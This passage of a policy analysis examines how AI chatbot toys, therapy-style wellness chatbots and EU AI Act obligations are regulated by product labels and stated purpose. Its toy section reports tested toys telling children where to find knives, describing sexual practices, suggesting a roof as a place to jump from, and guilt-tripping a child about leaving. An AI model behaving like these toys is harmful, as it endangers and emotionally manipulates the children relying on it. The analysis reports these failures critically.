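| FoloToy's Kumma (a teddy bear) | None given | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Discussed sex in detail |

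Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In short exchanges it usually gave a little information and changed the subject. In longer exchanges it explained sexual practices and brought up new ones itself, including role play between teachers and students. When the researchers switched the toy to a model from the French developer Mistral, it described step by step how to light a match.

Miko 3 was safer on these topics but clingier. When a researcher asked how it would feel if he left, it replied, "I would feel very sad if you went away". When another said he wanted to play with his friends, Miko 3 started a nursery-rhyme video.

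PIRG tested seven toys for its next report, in November 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters weakened as conversations went on. The bunny had failed in the same way the year before, and its maker had promised a "rigorous and detailed" review. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

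Other testers found similar problems. Common Sense Media, a group that rates products for families, judged 27% of the outputs in its tests inappropriate for children. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes a tester who posed as a child and asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from. It answered "Your roof or a window" and told the child to be safe. NBC News reporters heard a plush cat describe firing squads, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). After NBC shared its findings, Amazon, Target, Walmart and Macy's removed the cat, and several also removed the bunny or the panda.

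These tests show what adults could get certain toys to say, but they don't measure how often a child would hear it. Murray and colleagues call their results a sample, since the toys answered the same question differently at different times. Even the 27% depends on what the testers chose to ask. Few children would ask about "kink", as Murray and colleagues admit, but a four-year-old could easily ask where the matches are.

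### The bans in New York and California

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on November 24, 2026, as King reported in *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (2026). It starts on February 22, 2027, and lasts five years. The text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits anyone from making, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing or selling a "chatbot toy" in the state. A chatbot toy is an AI companion "embedded in or integrated with" a children's toy. The statute takes the meaning of both terms from other laws:

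1. A children's toy is a product that its manufacturer designed or intended for play by children aged 12 or younger. This is the federal definition.
2. An AI companion has the same meaning as in New York's 2025 law: a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue, all three together.

The governor's office described the law much more broadly. Its release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026), refers to toys that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids". Many such toys may remain legal. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) describes two hypothetical toy bears that give the same answer about dinosaurs. One plays a recorded fact and is unlikely to be a chatbot toy. The other is likely to be one because it remembers the child's favourite dinosaur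 and asks the next day about something that had worried her.

The definition does not include the faults that testers found. A bear that answered as Kumma did in 2025, but forgot each conversation when it ended, would probably stay on sale. Miko 3 might also stay on sale because it could remember a child's favourite colour for only a few prompts, even though it called itself the child's "friend and companion". The ban also has the same main weakness as the 2025 law, because a toy may escape it if its model is instructed never to raise the subject of feelings first.

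Mattel's 2015 Hello Barbie shows the opposite problem. The doll chose its replies from thousands of lines approved by writers, so it was far less likely to explain how to light a match, but it could bring up a detail from a conversation weeks earlier. The ban could cover the doll but not the bear, which does not remember past conversations, if the doll also asked unprompted about a child's feelings and its software counted as AI.

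California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867 on September 10, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) carries the final text. The law bans any toy that "includes a companion chatbot", as SB 243 defines one. The ban starts on January 1, 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), and ends on January 1, 2031. Because SB 243's definition depends on what the chatbot can do, instructing it not to ask about feelings doesn't exempt the toy. A toy bear that forgets past conversations is a harder case, because it is unclear whether the statute requires the ability to sustain a relationship. SB 243's exclusions also apply, so a handheld game with a talking character could fall outside the ban.

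The two states also enforce their bans differently. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. California's SB 867 relies on SB 243's private lawsuits, which only an injured person can bring. A toy that breaks California's ban but hasn't injured anyone may therefore go unchallenged under that provision.

New York's ban applies to every seller, but the Attorney General may sue only an "operator", someone who "operates or provides" the AI companion in the toy. A shop that only stocks the toy could argue that it does neither. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allowed action against anyone who broke the ban. Still, Amazon told TechSpot that it would restrict sales in places where such toys are illegal.

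Lawmakers in both states presented the bans as a pause. According to a California State Senate release, SB 867 would give lawmakers time to modernise the rules. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1, though the California Legislature's analysis lists the state's retailers' association among the opponents. New York's original bill called for an official study during the ban of what chatbot toys teach, whether children become dependent on them and whether parents use the controls, but the later text dropped it. The Toy Association, which represents the industry, opposes moratoriums and wants research instead. It is hard to disagree with the call for research, because without it New York's legislature may know little more when the ban expires in 2032 than it does now.

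### "For all ages", and the bear on a tablet

The definition of a toy in a California bill became harder to avoid as legislators amended it. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) show that the definition first covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play by children under 18. Legislators changed this to "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for such play, then lowered the age to 16. The new wording doesn't specify who must do the marketing, so an online seller could bring an adult's gadget under the definition by advertising it to children.

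A small furry robot sold "for all ages" may still be a children's toy in New York, because "all ages" includes 12 and under and the federal definition doesn't require children to be the only users. The company could argue that a football is also for all ages and isn't called a children's toy. But under the federal definition, packaging, advertising and what consumers commonly think the product is for also count, and the maker's own label counts only if it is reasonable. A furry robot in a box with cartoon animals on it is probably a children's toy, while a metal desk robot advertised to office workers probably isn't. The results would be the same in California but easier to reach, because marketing alone is enough there.

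Leaving out the age, as FoloToy and the seller of Robot MINI did, shouldn't help much for the same reasons. Labeling a product for older users shouldn't help much either if it is obviously for small children. The more than 155 child-safety groups and experts who wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Daily Voice reports that many listings promoted the toys for children as young as 3 but had age settings of 16 to 18. Those settings may be unrelated to the bans, and in California they would make no difference because the listings market the toys to three-year-olds.

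The table below illustrates the limits of a ban on one product category by comparing products that use the same model and the same bear persona. Every product except the last also remembers the child and asks her, unprompted, how she feels.

| Product | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Plush bear with the chatbot inside, for ages 3 and up | Banned | Banned |
| Plain plush bear that speaks through a paired tablet app | Probably banned | Unclear |
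| The bear as a character in a tablet app, with no toy | Legal | Legal |
| Plush bear made and sold for 14-year-olds | Legal | Banned |
| Furry robot "for all ages" | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| Plush bear that forgets each conversation | Probably legal | Unclear |

The second row depends on New York's phrase "integrated with", which could cover a toy and an app that work together. California's "includes" fits less well if the chatbot is on the family's tablet. This arrangement is plausible. Murray and colleagues note that some older smart toys talked through a family's Alexa speaker. Kumma and Curio's rocket both keep their electronics in a speaker zipped inside the plush, and a company could sell the two parts separately.

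Anyone can still sell the third product, with the same voice and memory, subject to each state's companion chatbot laws, including New York's October law on features for minors. One reason to treat the bear more strictly is that a three-year-old can take it to bed and talk to it with no parent nearby. Another, which Murray and colleagues point out, is that a toy may be a young child's first source of online information. But a parent who can't buy the bear may hand over the tablet instead, and a ban on toys wouldn't protect that child.

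### What model developers allow toy makers to build

Developers' own rules also treat the app and the toy differently. OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. Yet it lets toy companies build products with them for much younger children, provided that the companies "keep minors safe" and don't expose them to unsuitable content. A six-year-old who may not use ChatGPT may therefore talk to the same model through a toy.

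A second PIRG report, from March 2026, compared AI companies' age limits for users with their checks on developers. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar under-13s from their chatbots, and Anthropic bars under-18s. When PIRG applied for access to models as a developer of new products, only Anthropic asked what it planned to build and whether the product was for minors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

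Google's written rule for toy makers is stricter than OpenAI's because it forbids them from using Google's models in products intended for minors. PIRG nevertheless found at least five toys that sellers claimed used Gemini. The claims could be false, but Google evidently hadn't stopped the sellers from making them.

Toy makers can add stricter filters than a general chat app has, which is a reason to let them use these models. Curio's rocket, which seems to rely partly on OpenAI, mostly kept to its limits in the 2025 tests. The weakness is that the developer leaves the filters to a company it may know nothing about. OpenAI says that it monitors its service for violations and offers tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toy makers have to use those tools.

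Within about a week of PIRG's report on Kumma, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), and FoloToy paused its sales. By late December, Mattel, OpenAI's best-known toy-industry partner, had delayed its own AI toy, The National (2025) reported.

By March 2026 FoloToy was selling again and advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, though OpenAI told PIRG that the company was still cut off. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have lied, opened an account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. OpenAI didn't clear this up. The suspension and the bad publicity may both have contributed to Kumma's better results that November. But Kumma's owners could already choose between models from different developers in 2025, so a toy like this may stay on the market even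 if it loses one supplier.

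## Therapy, wellness and coaching: when the label decides

The maker of an app for anxious people can influence whether the app is regulated as a medical device, because US medical-device law depends largely on what a company says its product is for. The same chatbot can be a medical device if its maker says it treats an anxiety disorder, and an ordinary consumer product if its maker says it helps people manage stress.

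### Intended use and general wellness

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can consist entirely of software. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing a disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Makers generally need the FDA's authorisation before selling a device, except for the lowest-risk ones.

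The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes "intended use" as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, which is not the same as what the company privately had in mind. The agency can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design or the way the company distributes it. EU law relies on a similar concept, "intended purpose".

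A disclaimer doesn't decide whether a product is intended as treatment. If a company screened an app's new users for depression and instructed the model to deliver a course of therapy, the FDA could argue that the company intended treatment, even if its advertisements mentioned only "self-care". But design is weaker evidence of intent when the product adds little to a general-purpose model, because the model could already talk someone through a panic attack. In that case, most of the evidence comes from the company's claims.

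In 2016 Congress excluded software from the device definition if it is intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to disease. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance the FDA reissued on January 6, interprets this exclusion and adds an enforcement policy. If a product is intended only for general wellness and is low risk, the FDA doesn't plan to examine whether it is a device, or to enforce the device rules if it is.

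Under the FDA's guidance, a company may say that its app manages stress, promotes relaxation or boosts self-esteem. It may mention a disease only to say that a healthy habit "may help living well with" the condition or may reduce its risk, and only if medical opinion generally accepts the link. In one FDA example, an app tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help someone live well with anxiety. A claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" falls outside the policy.

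The guidance's examples of products that fail the low-risk condition are physical, such as sunlamps, lasers and implants. But it also recommends considering whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type. The agency regulates computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, so it could say that a chatbot delivering similar exercises isn't low risk.

However, that condition is part of the enforcement policy, not the exclusion that Congress wrote. Under the exclusion, software intended only to support a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease, isn't a device, however risky it is. To regulate a chatbot sold for managing stress, the FDA would probably have to show first that its maker intended it for something more.

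### What the FDA has said about therapy chatbots

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices, but none used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on an app maker's website. The closest products were prescription programs that don't hold conversations, such as Motivista, which the agency cleared in July for certain symptoms of schizophrenia. Tens of thousands of apps offer to monitor or support mental health, and the FDA says most mental health apps on sale are wellness products it hasn't reviewed.

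On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. It described a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults diagnosed with major depression, then loosened the conditions step by step until the users had no diagnosis and had only "been feeling sad". The committee was more comfortable with the chatbot's use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the committee agreed regulators need to separate wellness from medical care, especially for children, to "avoid scope creep".

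People who have been feeling sad are also likely customers for a wellness chatbot, and many of them will use ChatGPT instead. But according to the FDA's account, the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the meeting that it wouldn't focus on broadly available AI tools.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until October 19. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. It proposes rating each function's risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA would evaluate the final product rather than the underlying model, based on the product's intended use.

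On these scales, a bad reply to a suicidal user would rate as serious whatever the product was called. But the rating matters only if the product counts as a device, and the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify which functions count as devices. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

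### Illinois: who may offer therapy

State legislatures have moved faster. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. In *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, Shastri (2025) reports that Nevada also has a ban, with fines of up to $15,000.

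Illinois defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health". The word "improve" makes this definition much broader than the federal definition of a device. An app that promises only to relieve stress could be a wellness product under FDA rules and still count as therapy in Illinois.

Such an app is probably covered by an exception for "self-help materials and educational resources" that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. Renaming the product and dropping the therapy claims would meet the second condition, but it is less certain that a chatbot counts as "materials." A book or a recorded meditation clearly does, while a program that responds to one person's troubles is more like a service.

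People seem to read the Act as a rule about claims. Shastri describes the Illinois and Nevada laws as banning products that claim to provide mental health treatment, and the law firm HeplerBroom advises anyone offering an AI system for self-help not to claim to provide therapy or mental health services. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) draws a slightly different line, between meditation guides such as Calm, which the law doesn't ban, and services that offer mental health support by promising to be always available. On that reading, a wellness app that tells users "I'm always here for you" might fall under the ban.

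The Act's strictest rules apply to licensed therapists. They may not let AI engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. If a therapist's own chatbot told a client "I'd care", the therapist would probably be breaking the law. The same reply from a general assistant would probably be lawful under the Act, because nobody offers it as a mental health service.

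### Utah: what a reasonable person would believe

Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates them. Shastri reports that they must protect users' health information and clearly disclose that they aren't human.

The state's definition depends partly on how the product appears to users. It covers AI that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe it can. Gluck and Fryc found similar tests in bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana, which exclude scripted output and tools that only sort people by need.

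Under a test like this, renaming an "AI therapist" a "wellness coach" is evidence of what users will believe, but it isn't decisive. If the chatbot still asks how long the low mood has lasted and sets exercises for the week, a reasonable person may well think it is treating them. To fall outside the rule, a company would have to make the product feel different, which is harder than editing a website. General assistants are a difficult case because many people believe ChatGPT can help with depression, but most of its conversations are nothing like therapy.

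Bills in Alabama and Oklahoma would have been easier to avoid. Gluck and Fryc describe them as covering systems "intentionally designed or modified" for counselling or similar support. An operator that left a general-purpose model unmodified and said nothing about therapy would therefore have had a good argument that it was exempt.

### Chatbots that pose as professionals

Other laws concern how a bot describes itself. Tobey and colleagues report that several of the companion chatbot laws forbid operators from programming or allowing a bot to present itself as a mental health professional. At least eight other laws cover only mental health bots, and some of these include a similar rule. Colorado extends the idea to other professions, including dietitians and attorneys.

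A "companion" that tells a user it is a licensed psychologist breaks the rule just as a "therapist" does, so renaming the product makes no difference. Because the rule uses the word "permit", this holds even if the operator never told the bot to make the claim. But a bot that never claims a licence can keep having the same conversations, so filtering out a few kinds of sentence may be enough to comply.

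General chatbots also take on the role of therapist. The FDA's summary cites an August 2025 article in which Ruben Circelli of PCMag tested a therapist persona in Grok and called its answers "terrifying". The persona's name is itself a claim, so xAI would find it hard to say that the persona has nothing to do with therapy. But as with Grok's companion characters, the outcome would depend on whether a regulator judges the persona or the app.

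Federal action has been more tentative. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, opened inquiries, which are not accusations of wrongdoing, into seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Grok, according to Shastri. The agency asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, a broader question than whether their bots pose as therapists.

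### The same conversations under a new name

A company could call its chatbot an "AI therapist for depression", then rename it a "wellness coach" and drop every mention of depression without changing the software.

| Rule | What mainly decides | Does the new name change the product's status? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Intended use, shown largely by claims | Probably, unless the design shows an intent to treat |
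| Illinois | Whether it is a service to improve mental health, and whether it purports to be therapy | Probably |
| Utah | Therapist-like conversation, and what the supplier claims or a reasonable person believes | Possibly not |
| Bans on posing as a professional | What the bot says about itself | No |

"Coach" and "wellness" work in much the same way. "Companion" is a riskier choice because it can move a product from the therapy rules to a companion chatbot law. California's capability test may well cover the product under any of the three names. Connecticut goes further for minors by testing whether a companion bot could foreseeably offer mental health services. Illinois isn't among the twelve states with companion laws, so the word is less risky there.

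### Companies that relabelled or withdrew

Karin Andrea Stephan, the chief executive of Earkick, told Shastri that the company at first avoided calling its cartoon panda chatbot a therapist. When users began to use the word in reviews, the company adopted it so that the app would show up in searches. In late September 2025 it dropped therapy and medical terms, and its website's "empathetic AI counselor" became a "chatbot for self care". Shastri doesn't report a reason for this change, though it came soon after the new state laws. Earkick stayed available in Illinois, whose law Stephan called "very muddy".

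Slingshot AI launched its app, Ash, on July 22, 2025, with a press release titled *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*. Two weeks later, Axios reported that Ash carried disclaimers saying it was no replacement for therapy, and that people in Illinois could no longer set up a profile. By October, the company was telling people there that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving other chatbots "free to cause harm".

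Slingshot AI's slides on the FDA's website describe Ash as a "consumer wellbeing app" for "daily struggles like stress, relationships, and more". The FDA's list of wellness claims includes stress but not therapy. The company may have changed its mind about what Ash was or described it differently to different audiences.

In January 2026 Slingshot withdrew its app Ash from the United Kingdom, telling users it was concerned that the app might conflict with regulations (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*). Aguilar adds that British rules leave little room for a product to avoid device status by claiming to be for wellness.

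Two other companies closed their products entirely. Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot around the start of July 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The founder of Yara AI closed his therapy app that November because he had decided it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems (*The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, Fortune, 2025). Regulation doesn't seem to have been his main reason.

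The research institute Data & Society goes further in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), accusing many developers of deliberately presenting chatbots as wellness or companionship tools so that the device rules won't apply. Earkick's rewording fits that description, but an honest company could have made the same change to stop overstating what its app could do.

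### Is a line based on claims good enough?

There are good practical reasons to draw the line by what a company claims. A company knows its planned claims before launch, so it can work out whether the rules apply to its product without reviewing thousands of transcripts. The FDA could hardly review tens of thousands of apps, and few people would want it to require a clinical trial for an app that plays rain sounds. A claim to treat depression can also do harm in itself if someone relies on it instead of seeing a doctor.

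Reason (2025) argues that these chatbots should be lightly regulated because they help people and aren't professional therapy. It cites a ten-week study by Ash's developers in which 72% of users reported less loneliness and 75% reported more social support. These figures are fairly weak evidence because they are self-reported and come from the company that sells the app.

Its other example, Therabot, is better. This chatbot, from a team based at Dartmouth College, reduced symptoms of depression by 51% in what Shastri calls the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. But the researchers compared its users with people who didn't use it, which can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of getting any attention. The team also monitored every conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful. And Therabot was meant to treat diagnosed conditions,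 so a rule based on a product's claims would regulate it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about unmonitored wellness apps.

Companies can also apply the line more easily than users can. The FDA acknowledges that people may not know the difference between a medical device and a wellness app. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) mentions a survey in which 28% of respondents had used a chatbot for health, and 60% of those had used AI as "a personal therapist". About one respondent in six had therefore used AI this way, at a time when the FDA had authorised no such product.

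A chatbot sold for stress relief will respond to whatever the user brings up, including suicide, whereas a fixed product such as a rain-sound app does roughly what its label promises. Stephan told Shastri that Earkick has a "panic button" for calling a trusted person, but was never designed for suicide prevention. That fairly describes the company's intentions, but a user in crisis may not choose an app based on what it was designed for.

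The worst problem is probably that the rules give companies a reason not to test their products. A company that builds a chatbot for depression, tests it and wants to advertise the result has to go through the FDA, as Woebot tried to do. A competitor with the same model can skip the trial, write "self care" on its website and start selling. Illinois offers the careful company even less, because its Act has no route for showing that an app is safe and effective. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory runs the Therabot research, raised this objection with Shastri, though he also thinks the whole field should move much more cautiously.

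## The EU AI Act: stated purpose and who answers when it changes

The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on what a company says its product is for. It takes this approach across many fields and has a rule for cases where another company gives the product a new purpose.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work, such as an employer using hiring software.

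### How a system becomes high-risk

Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An AI system in this group is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and a third party must assess the product.

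A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III to the Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists only certain uses within each area. In employment, for example, they include recruiting or selecting people.

The Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Classification therefore depends mostly on documents that the provider writes. But one listed use is enough to make a system high-risk, so adding a second purpose doesn't help a provider avoid that classification, though it would under a "sole purpose" rule.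 A hiring tool may also be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, as Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

A general assistant's documents might not name any particular use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Banning a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. A company whose terms forbid use in hiring but whose website shows the assistant ranking job applicants would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system.

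This goes beyond what the definition clearly covers. A provider that advertises its assistant "for any task" has arguably specified hiring as a use, but one that describes no uses has not obviously specified anything. The guidelines are a draft, and even a final version wouldn't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could reject this part. Still, a developer that ignored them would take a considerable risk, because national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading.

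None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under other EU safety laws | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Some products will have longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the Act's cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model of system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For a product built on a general-purpose model, replacing that model with a newer one probably counts as a significant change, since the model provides most of the product's functionality. A provider might therefore keep an old model in its product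 longer than it otherwise would.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system even though its intended purpose is on the Annex III list. The system must be intended for at least one of these tasks:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
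- preparing for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance at work.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a procedural task, and sorting CVs by the vacancy applied for presumably is too. But labelling material "useful" or "less useful", or scoring it, is a value judgement and doesn't qualify. A CV screener that ranks applicants would almost certainly fail for a second reason, because ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling.

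A company might try to split the screener into a program that summarises CVs, another that scores them and a third that sorts the results, then claim the exemption for the first and third. Under the guidelines, all three would count as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about an applicant. The same applies to AI agents that work together. This addresses one kind of repackaging fairly directly, and few of the US chatbot laws have a similar provision.

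Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must write down their reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. An authority can later reclassify the system, and can also penalize a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules.

A provider that admits its tool is for hiring but claims this exemption because the task is minor has to register, which leaves a record. A provider that keeps hiring out of its intended purpose doesn't need the exemption and has nothing to register, even if people use its general assistant to rank thousands of applicants a day in violation of its terms.

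### Duties that come with the model

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Whatever product the model is put into, its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities,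 and report serious incidents.

A code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a developer to decide who within the company owns each systemic risk, who supports and monitors that work, who oversees it and who provides assurance that it is being done. The developer must then give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so enforcement seems to have begun in some form.

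These duties do little for someone whose CV a chatbot has misjudged. The definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, which unfair hiring can violate. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also rank CVs unfairly.

### Article 25: a new purpose can mean a new provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

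1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
3. changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it normally has to help the new one. Under the July 2026 text, that help includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

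The third trigger is the one that matters for repackaging. How well it works depends on who changes the purpose, and how.

### One assistant and two ways to screen CVs

Suppose a developer sells a general assistant. Its terms forbid use in hiring and every other listed area, and its advertising and examples are consistent with those terms. On the Commission's reading, the assistant is not high-risk.

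A small firm now writes instructions telling the assistant to score job applicants, adds a page for uploading CVs, and sells the result as a CV screener under its own name. This changes the intended purpose to recruitment, and the scoring rules out the Article 6(3) exemption, so the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. It would also be the provider if it built the screener directly on the model instead of the finished assistant, because it would have developed its own system. From December 2027 it will have to manage the screener's risks, test it before sale, document how it works, design it for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

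An employer that buys the screener is a deployer. It must follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the screener, keep the screener's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the screener on them. If it has reason to think the screener presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the firm and the authorities.

The developer keeps its duties for the model. Its prohibition kept the assistant out of the high-risk category and freed the developer from having to help the firm, but it did not stop the firm from building the screener. Only the developer can enforce its own terms, and it may not check closely for violations, as the toy makers' access to adult models suggests.

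The prohibition makes the firm's job harder, because the firm has to document and test a product whose most important part it didn't make, without the help that Article 25 would otherwise guarantee. It can still run the screener on sample CVs and use the general information that developers must give to companies building on their models. If that isn't enough to meet the requirements, the firm can't lawfully sell the screener.

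The clause that frees the developer is untidily drafted. It begins "This paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph contains the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. Read literally, the clause also removes that protection from a developer that forbids high-risk use. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, because the rest of the clause is only about cooperation. Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement on information and technical access with whoever supplies the model or system inside it, and makes no exception for a supplier that forbade the use. The developer could say that it never agreed to supply a hiring tool, which would leave the firm selling its screener without the required agreement.

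In the second case, a recruiter whose employer hasn't bought a screener pastes forty CVs into the assistant's ordinary chat window and asks for the best five. The model and the task may be the same as in the first case, but it is unclear whether anyone has the high-risk duties.

One reading is that the employer has misused the assistant. The Act's term for this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside the intended purpose, according to the draft guidelines. The intended purpose is set by the *provider*, so a recruiter can't change it by typing a request. The assistant would stay outside the high-risk category, and the employer would not have a deployer's duties.

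On the other reading, the employer has changed the assistant's purpose and become its provider. Article 25 applies to deployers and to general-purpose systems, so its drafters must have had cases like this in mind. But a company with one recruiter and a chat subscription would then have to complete a conformity assessment of an assistant that another company built.

The most sensible line is probably between a single request and an established practice. A recruiter who tries the prompt once in the chat window has misused the assistant, but an employer that writes the prompt into its hiring procedure and uses it for every vacancy has given the assistant a new purpose, at least for its own use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and where to draw this line is the most important question for them to answer.

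The third row of the table changes one fact: the developer forbids hiring in its terms but promotes it in its advertising.

| Case | Developer | Firm selling the screener | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener built on the assistant, hiring consistently excluded | Model duties; no duty to help under Article 25(2) | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties |
| Plain chat window, hiring consistently excluded | Model duties | None involved | Unclear: none of the high-risk duties, or all of a provider's |
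| Plain chat window, hiring excluded in the terms but promoted in advertising | Model duties and provider's duties | None involved | Deployer's duties |

The applicant is least protected in the second row, even though the developer there was more careful than the one in the third. EU data protection law still applies to her CV in every case.

### Does a purpose-based law suit general models?

The main scholarly criticism of the Act is that it assumes each system has a purpose that somebody can state in advance. This assumption is reasonable for software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no such purpose, and its developer can't foresee all its uses. The developer also has an incentive to state the purpose narrowly, while the harm to an applicant depends on how someone uses the model.

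However, the Act no longer depends only on the first stated purpose. The duties on models apply whatever the product is, and Article 25 passes the provider's duties to whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose. This division has some merit, because the firm selling the CV screener knows it is for hiring and can test it on CVs, while the developer of a general assistant can't sensibly test it for every possible use.

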